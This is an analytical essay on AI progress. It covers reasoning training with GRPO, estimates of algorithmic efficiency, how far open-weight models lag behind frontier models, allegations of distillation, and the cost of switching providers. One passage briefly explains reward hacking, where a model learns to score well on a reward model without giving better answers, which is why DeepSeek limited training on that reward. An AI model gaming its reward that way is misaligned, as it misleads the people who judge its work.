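| Correct solutions out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on the model, but the model learns nothing from problems it always fails, so the method works only if the model already gets some answers right.

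In each training round, DeepSeek's first model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 rounds. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but did not tell it how to reason. A solution with a faulty argument scored as well as a sound one if it reached the right answer.

### From o1 to the rest of the field

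OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. It tested both on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, o1-preview 45 per cent, and o1 74 per cent. Scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem.

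DeepSeek followed four months later, in January 2025. Its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to GRPO. During training, its score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when it took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Some of the improvement came late, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens.

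Other developers soon adopted reasoning training. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, from June 2025, cites Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, an open-source training system called DAPO and several methods for shortening such models' reasoning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that every model that had raised the frontier since October 2024 was a reasoning model. These included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3.

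By late 2026 the method was routine. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls reinforcement learning the second stage of training. School competitions were no longer much of a test for models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) notes that an OpenAI model has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

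Developers have extended the method to agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. For example, the model might make several attempts to fix a bug, each with many actions, and a program then checks whether the software works. The advantage calculation stays the same, but each attempt takes longer, and it is harder to tell which actions led to the reward.

Models are harder to train on tasks without a simple checker. For these tasks, DeepSeek trained R1, its finished model, with a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how helpful an answer is. The reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. DeepSeek used the reward model's scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 training rounds, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better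 answers.

The gains are still clearest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability. On three of them, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models much for such conditions. The fourth measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

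### Why rivals could adopt it so quickly

A developer could add reasoning training to a model it already had. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and kept its architecture. No other company had to change at the same time, and users could type questions as before.

Reasoning training also ran on existing chips. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it used nearly as much computation as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. Both models were probably trained on older servers. Newer servers would make reasoning training somewhat more efficient, but developers didn't have to wait for them.

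Partly for competitive reasons, OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text. But rivals already knew from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it worked better. DeepSeek then published the formula for its training algorithm, GRPO, along with its scoring rules and many of its settings, and let anyone download the models. GRPO was a simpler version of a 2017 algorithm that was already common in language-model training, so many engineers knew most of what they needed.

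Reasoning training therefore brought large gains and was easy to adopt, two advantages that had also helped neural networks displace hand-designed features. But developers gave up very little to adopt it, whereas vision researchers who adopted neural networks had to give up SIFT and Fisher vectors. The rapid spread of reasoning training is good evidence that AI companies quickly copy useful additions, but much weaker evidence that they would abandon something they had invested in heavily.

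### What it displaced and what it did not

Worked solutions written by people stopped being the main way to teach reasoning. R1-Zero was trained without any, and without supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

DeepSeek brought the older methods back to make R1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before using GRPO. It then fine-tuned the model again, on about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with reinforcement learning that included the reward models. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made the model easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. Translation companies had made the opposite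 choice when they accepted networks that were harder to interpret in return for accuracy.

Developers also shifted their emphasis away from ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models on a fixed collection of code. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

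Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. This is probably mostly right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation reasoning models use when they answer. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. His exception is GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

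Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the way OpenAI measured the loss could have produced this pattern. He doubts that it did, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. If the change is real, companies had not abandoned pretraining, and the years of emphasis on reasoning were a temporary shift.

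OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning can greatly change what a model achieves at a given pretraining loss, so that loss alone is a poor guide to capability. The two views are compatible. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model use it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to tasks. GRPO's advantage calculation supports this, since a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from trying it.

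Pretraining and gradient descent both survived the change. So did the transformer, at least in the open-weight models whose designs are public.

### How fast methods improve

Reasoning training is only one of many improvements, and researchers have tried to measure their combined effect. Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, so it can compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

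capability = k × log(training computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used the same methods at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

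This figure is very uncertain, mainly because of k. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4, while the third gives 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also count only the computation used in training. Reasoning models use more computation when they answer, so part of the apparent saving is computation that has moved from training to running the model.

An older estimate is much lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this one is for a fixed level of performance in vision and the other is for the changing frontier in language models. Many innovations, like the transformer, also help more in larger training runs, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against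 a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), so no single yearly rate applies at every scale.

Kaplan's essay offers more recent evidence. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far below outside estimates. This figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models could have used more. Even so, better methods must have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's progress.

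It is less clear how much of the recent pace comes from reasoning training. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities began to improve about 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so something else may have started the acceleration. But their test also produced false positives in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. The LessWrong post suggests that reasoning training may have given a one-time boost while the computation used for it caught up with that used for pretraining, moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Progress has stayed fast since, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate that AI's help with research probably explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

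### Whether steady improvement counts as turnover

A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency does not necessarily mean rapid turnover. Efficiency can rise quickly without any new replacement, as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM showed. Adding a stage such as reasoning training also raises efficiency while leaving the earlier methods in place.

Adding a later stage of training can still weaken lock-in, because developers may not need to replace pretraining if the later stage can correct a fault in the pretrained model. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning already teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to solve problems. But the later stage has to remove the fault, not just hide it, and developers can't establish that from higher scores on checkable problems.

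Adding new methods to older ones may also make the older ones harder to replace. Companies have built collections of problems, automatic checkers and software for agents around pretrained models. Most of this would still be useful with a different architecture, because GRPO only needs a model that can write several solutions and give each one a probability. It would be far less useful without pretraining, because a network that started from random weights would almost never solve a problem and so would have little to learn from.

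## How open-weight models catch up with the frontier

DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Since then the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed within months of the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. If rivals can match a leading model that quickly, no company's lead looks secure enough to lock anyone in. But a company can lose its lead to rivals that work the same way, which would leave the method and the approach as entrenched as before.

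### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far behind an open-weight model is by finding the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the same set of tests.

lag = date of comparison − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. By the same measure, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight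 model, released on 1 December 2026.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag is longer than the lag at release. If a new open-weight leader arrives every 120 days, each 64 days behind the frontier at release, the lag rises from 64 to 184 days before the next one replaces it, and averages 124 days. Some published figures are averages and others are lags at release, so they can differ even when they describe the same models.

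This kind of lag can also be measured only in hindsight. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), tried to estimate a forward lag for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Extending the trends of two Chinese developers gave about 8.7 months, with a range from 6.6 to 12.5. Yet Kimi K3 was only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the same index when measured backwards. The forward figure is a guess about future releases, but it is more relevant to a company that wants to know how long its lead will last.

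### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, the lag was four months, with an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day of the later period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best available model was not clearly ahead of it. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated two models as level if the open-weight one came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright would have made the lag six months, a bigger difference than the rise from three months to four.

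Other groups have measured particular abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking problems and had them attack simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

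| Ability | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
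| Cybersecurity | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread in estimates of how far open-weight models lag. When Kimi K3 came out, it was about 1.5 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about 5 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot's own announcement of the model listed 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 points out that none of them tested long texts or cybersecurity.

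The choice of tasks can determine whether the lag seems to be disappearing. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a line to the falling lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). When he did the same for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's index, which is a different one, put the lag at 93 days.

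Developers can also train on problems that resemble public tests, which raises scores more than ability. A comparison of results on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Even so, Epoch AI cites open models' weaker results on private tests as a reason to think its four-month estimate of the lag is too short. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible, which an index built from older tasks would miss.

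All of these figures exclude models that companies have not released. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. Customers choosing between products can ignore unreleased models, but the published lags are probably too short for judging which company is ahead in research.

### Whether an open-weight model has ever led

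No open-weight model has clearly led on a broad measure. AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and the most capable have always been closed. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that open-weight models had matched closed models several times without overtaking them.

Kimi K3 has the best claim to have led on a narrower measure. It came first in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combination of four agent tests. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks represent real work well. By Mozilla's count, the top four models on the Intelligence Index on 1 September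 were closed and the next four were open-weight.

### How followers catch up

Most open-weight developers have far less computation than the companies they are chasing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models) combined. An improvement that helps everyone equally doesn't reduce that disadvantage, so followers need something that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

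Published methods help followers catch up, and so does knowing that something works. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But leaders also read the followers' papers, and a company that learns of a new method may still need about three months for a training run.

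Cloutier and colleagues think copying is getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model does something new, and find that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up each time. Catching up took 8.5 months after the first reasoning model and 4.8 months after Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. The trend rests on only three data points and on tests the group chose. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, another leading model of the agent era, and on Raschka's index the original R1 matched o1-preview in half of the 8.5 months.

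Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but this probably helps developers that are behind less than it seems, because researchers also move to the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers roughly twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for cost of living, and many researchers leave universities for companies with more computing power.

Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model small enough for one consumer graphics chip could match the frontier from a year or less before. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation and all of its methods would be log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years behind, or about 15 months, if budgets stayed constant. Growing budgets would shorten the delay,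 and the sixfold figure is very uncertain, but something else is probably helping followers keep the lag to four months.

Distillation is a likely explanation. When a developer uses distillation to change a model's architecture, as described earlier, it owns both models and can copy the first one's probabilities. A rival can usually see only the text that a closed model writes, so it sends the model many questions and fine-tunes its own model to imitate the answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this can cut the computation needed several-fold. A fivefold cut would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one, and the same calculation would then give a lag of about 4.6 months, which is close to the measured lag. A threefold cut, which is also consistent with the estimate, would give about eight months.

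Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, and the version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, so followers still have to build their own problems and checkers for it.

### The dispute over distillation

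In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation can be a legitimate technique, but object to companies breaking American providers' terms of use and hiding behind networks of resellers to get round bans on Chinese customers. They say the six companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

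China rejects the charge. The Chinese embassy called a similar accusation in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

Distillation could have helped the Chinese companies a great deal, but it was probably not enough by itself. Developers can distil R1's reasoning with about 4 billion tokens, so billions of tokens could make a big difference to the later stages of training. But pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and the companies had to do it themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu also use more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, which would be odd if they were mostly copying answers.

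How much distillation matters will become clearer if American companies manage to stop it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios expects that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves. Companies could also keep their best models to themselves. If the lag then grew to a year, that would show that today's short lag depended on the leaders selling access to the models their rivals were copying.

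### Chip controls as a brake

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China is behind in making its own. Companies can get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud, so how much the controls hold back Chinese models depends partly on whether the United States closes those routes. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It could even widen, because American companies are building far larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said it may already be widening.

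A shortage of chips could also slow releases, which would lengthen the average lag even if each new model started 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the average lag would be 64 days plus three months, or about five months. With one release a year, it would be about eight months. Other developers would fill some of the gaps. Amazon doesn't face these controls, but its model Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best open-weight models would probably still fall further behind the frontier.

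### If progress speeds up

A constant lag means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months and that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6, and at one month it would be 21. A customer might accept a model that handles slightly shorter tasks, but not one limited to an hour's work when a rival model can do half a week's.

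The lag might also shrink if whatever speeds up the leaders' research speeds up copying too. But Epoch AI warns that the leaders can run more copies of the best models to help with their research, which could widen the gap even if their tenfold advantage in computation doesn't grow. A lag of a few months is therefore reassuring about lock-in to a supplier only while customers can do without a few months' progress.

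### Imitation and replacement

Imitation weakens a supplier's hold on its customers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so customers will always have a fallback at most some months behind the model they were using.

Open-weight models that catch up may make the leading model easier to replace while further locking in the method used to train it. In Arthur's model, each adopter of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, and a follower that copies the leader is one more adopter. DeepSeek adopted reasoning training and published a detailed account of how it had trained R1, which other developers could use to do the same kind of training. Similarly, when Remington's rivals began to offer QWERTY keyboards, typists no longer needed a Remington, but QWERTY became even harder to replace.

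Distillation doesn't tie followers to an architecture, because a network of any design can learn from text. But it could spread the leader's mistakes, since several competitors may train on the leading model's answers and pick up a subtle fault that shows in them. The market would look competitive to customers who switched between these companies, even as the "foundational imprints" that worry Jedlička passed from one company's models to another's.

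Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of computation pushes followers towards risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a leader has more to lose from a failure because its training runs cost many times more. Several open-weight developers have experimented with linear attention, for instance. But so far these experiments have modified the transformer rather than replaced it, and the largest changes of recent years, including the transformer and reasoning training, came from Google and OpenAI. An open-weight model that took the lead with a method the leaders had passed over would be much better evidence against lock-in than another model that matched them a few months later.

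## What it costs to switch between model providers

Rivals can now match a leading model within months, but this weakens the leader's hold only on customers who can switch easily. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can try another in a minute. A bank that has built a model into its loan processing has far more to redo.

### What a customer has to redo

A business that uses a model inside its own software faces several kinds of work when it changes provider:

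- Prompts, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. Engineers adjust them by trial and error, and wording that suits one model may suit another badly.
- Tests. The business has to check the new model on its own cases, especially rare ones where a mistake would be expensive.
- Connections to tools. A model that looks up orders or sends emails does so by writing commands for other programs, and a new model may use the same tools less reliably.
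- Security review. Lawyers and security staff have to approve where the new provider stores data and how long it keeps them.
- Contracts. A business that has promised to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount may have to pay two providers until the agreement ends.

Upgrading to a newer model from the same provider is normally cheaper than switching providers. The business still has to recheck its prompts and tools, but it can usually keep its contract and security approval.

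Consumers who switch chatbots have no tests to run, but they lose their past conversations and whatever the old one has stored about them, such as their diet or their children's names. They can copy some of this across by hand. They also have to learn what the new chatbot does well and when to distrust it.

Common interfaces remove some of these costs. Businesses reach a model through an API, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Many providers use similar formats, so an engineer may have to change only a few lines of code to switch. OpenRouter, the leading routing service, gives developers a single interface to hundreds of models from different companies. Demirer and colleagues explain that OpenRouter can choose a host for each request by price or speed, and that developers can name a fallback model. It charges 5.5 per cent on the credits customers buy, so a business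 that buys $10,000 of credits a month pays $550 in fees. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's Claude alongside other models, so their cloud customers can sometimes change models without finding a new supplier.

Routers and shared formats let a business send the same request to a different model, but they can't make that model respond as the old one did. The business still has to revise its prompts and repeat its tests.

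### Fast turnover, concentrated use

Demirer and colleagues' evidence of turnover comes mainly from OpenRouter. In early December 2025, the ten most popular models there had about 60 per cent of all usage, measured in tokens, up from about 30 per cent in September. In February, none of the ten had come out. A leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. The leading company changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI then took a large share from both with a cheap model for programmers.

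OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch between models. Many are young companies that build apps, nearly half of recent usage was for programming, and a developer who wanted to stay with one model would have little reason to pay for a router. Turnover is probably slower in the rest of the market.

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers are probably more established. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But in June 2025, most firms that used several models put over 90 per cent of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting.

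The Azure figures show how firms divide their work between models, whereas multi-homing usually means using several competing suppliers. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm that did 95 per cent of its work with one OpenAI model and the rest with another would count as using two models but have only one supplier.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that OpenRouter users of two popular programming assistants, Cline and Roo Code, divided their work among models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. But each app's total combines many people's choices, so each user could have used only one model.

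Much of the turnover on OpenRouter also took place between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. Anthropic's customers were upgrading, and few of its rivals' customers seem to have switched to Claude.

Fradkin was puzzled that customers stayed with Claude when switching looked easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored 72.9 per cent on a programming benchmark, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude without extended reasoning. Claude may have been the better product in ways the benchmark missed, or it may have worked better with particular programming tools. Only the second explanation is a switching cost, and usage data alone can't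 show which is right.

In *State of AI*, a later study of OpenRouter, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report that new open-weight models could win substantial traffic within weeks, which they take as a sign of "low switching friction". They also found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than people who joined later, and suggest that these early users had found a model that suited their needs particularly well. (All five researchers work for OpenRouter or the investment firm a16z.) A new model can grow quickly by winning new tasks and users who switch readily, even if people with a working system don't switch to it.

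### Why a buyer might skip a release

Suppose a new model comes out every four months, and each is worth $2,000 a month more to a business than the last. If switching costs $10,000, adopting a release as soon as it appears gains the business only 4 × $2,000 = $8,000 before the next one arrives, so it does better to skip that release and switch to the next. If switching costs $3,000, the business should adopt every release.

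A business that skips releases pays for fewer switches but misses some of the improvement. The table shows the average monthly total of these two costs.

| Cost of each switch | Takes every release | Takes every second release | Takes every third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $750 | $1,375 | $2,250 |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,250 | $2,833 |
| $30,000 | $7,500 | $4,750 | $4,500 |

For example, a business that faces a $10,000 cost and takes every second release pays $10,000 once in eight months. It also misses $8,000 of value during the four months when it is one release behind. The total is $18,000, or $2,250 a month.

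Suppose that every business faces the $10,000 cost, and that half of them switch at each release. Half the market would adopt each new model immediately and drop it eight months later. Market shares would turn over very rapidly, even though every business skipped half of the new models.

Customers can be even more loyal to a provider. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the best model, still four months apart, and that upgrading to the same company's newer model costs $1,000 while switching companies costs $10,000. Over eight months, a loyal customer spends $1,000 on one upgrade and misses $8,000 of value while the rival is ahead, for a total of $9,000. Always using the best model would require two switches and cost $20,000, so customers stay with their provider even when the rival is ahead. Following the leader would be worthwhile only if each switch cost less than $4,500.

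These examples assume that every business values an improvement equally and knows its value in advance. In practice, many businesses learn whether a model is better for them only by testing it, and that testing is a large part of the switching cost.

### Old versions in use

Old model versions stay in use after newer ones come out. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of business spending on Claude models in July 2026 from Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and bills. Opus 4.8 was far ahead with 28.0 per cent of spending, but Opus 4.6 still had 6.9 per cent, four times as much as its successor, Opus 4.7, with 1.7 per cent. Perhaps customers who upgrade quickly had already moved from 4.7 to 4.8, while slower ones had stayed on 4.6.

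Some customers stay with an older or weaker model because it is cheaper, not because they are locked in. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic a month after its release, although it was then the most capable model on the market. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* adds that some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

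### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Ramp also publishes the best-known figures on which AI companies American businesses pay. Its adoption rate for each AI company is the share of businesses on Ramp's platform that paid that company any amount in a given month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the rates for October 2026 as 44.8 per cent for Anthropic, 40.6 per cent for OpenAI and 6.3 per cent for SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

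The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption depends on which version of Ramp's data one uses. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that this happened in April 2026. Ramp then changed its method to capture more business spending, and published the May figures and the change since April in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Subtracting that change from the May figures shows OpenAI still ahead in April.

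| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April, implied by the revised series | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In the revised series, the lead changed hands in May. The revision raised OpenAI's April figure by 7.3 points, which is more than the gap between the two companies in any month since, so small differences between them may depend on Ramp's method.

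The October figures also show that many businesses paid more than one provider. Across all providers, 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for AI, but the rates for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, so at least the difference, 28.6 per cent, paid both. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI and about 70 per cent of OpenAI's customers, so most of OpenAI's business customers on Ramp had already done the paperwork needed to buy from Anthropic.

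Adoption is a poor guide to how much each company earns. A business that pays OpenAI $20 and Anthropic $20,000 counts as one adopter of each. In the second quarter of 2026, when their adoption rates were close, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and OpenAI had about $6.7 billion from consumers as well as businesses, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue, so a few large customers can change total spending while barely changing adoption rates.

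Spending also fluctuates more. Among businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking tool, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3 to 60.5 per cent between a week in late September and a week in late October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2 to 35.1 per cent. But over October as a whole, token spending grew by 2.1 per cent for OpenAI and 0.5 per cent for Anthropic, according to Kharazian's figures, so comparing two single weeks probably exaggerates the change.

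The order is different again in OpenRouter's data. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024. He notes that neither OpenRouter nor Ramp covers the large companies that negotiate their own contracts, buy through a cloud provider or manage their spending elsewhere.

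### New customers or switchers

One company can overtake another without taking any of its customers. Between May and October, Anthropic's adoption rate on Ramp rose by 3.8 points and OpenAI's rose by 1.1. Some businesses may have left OpenAI while others joined, but there was no net loss.

In March 2026, Anthropic received over 73 per cent of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from half ten weeks earlier, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). First-time buyers have no old prompts or contracts to give up, so their preferences can shift quickly even if existing customers find it expensive to leave.

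Demand for AI has grown so fast that a company can lose market share while its sales rise. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Google's share of business spending on APIs fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year, while total business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API income still more than doubled (5.4 × 9/21 ≈ 2.3).

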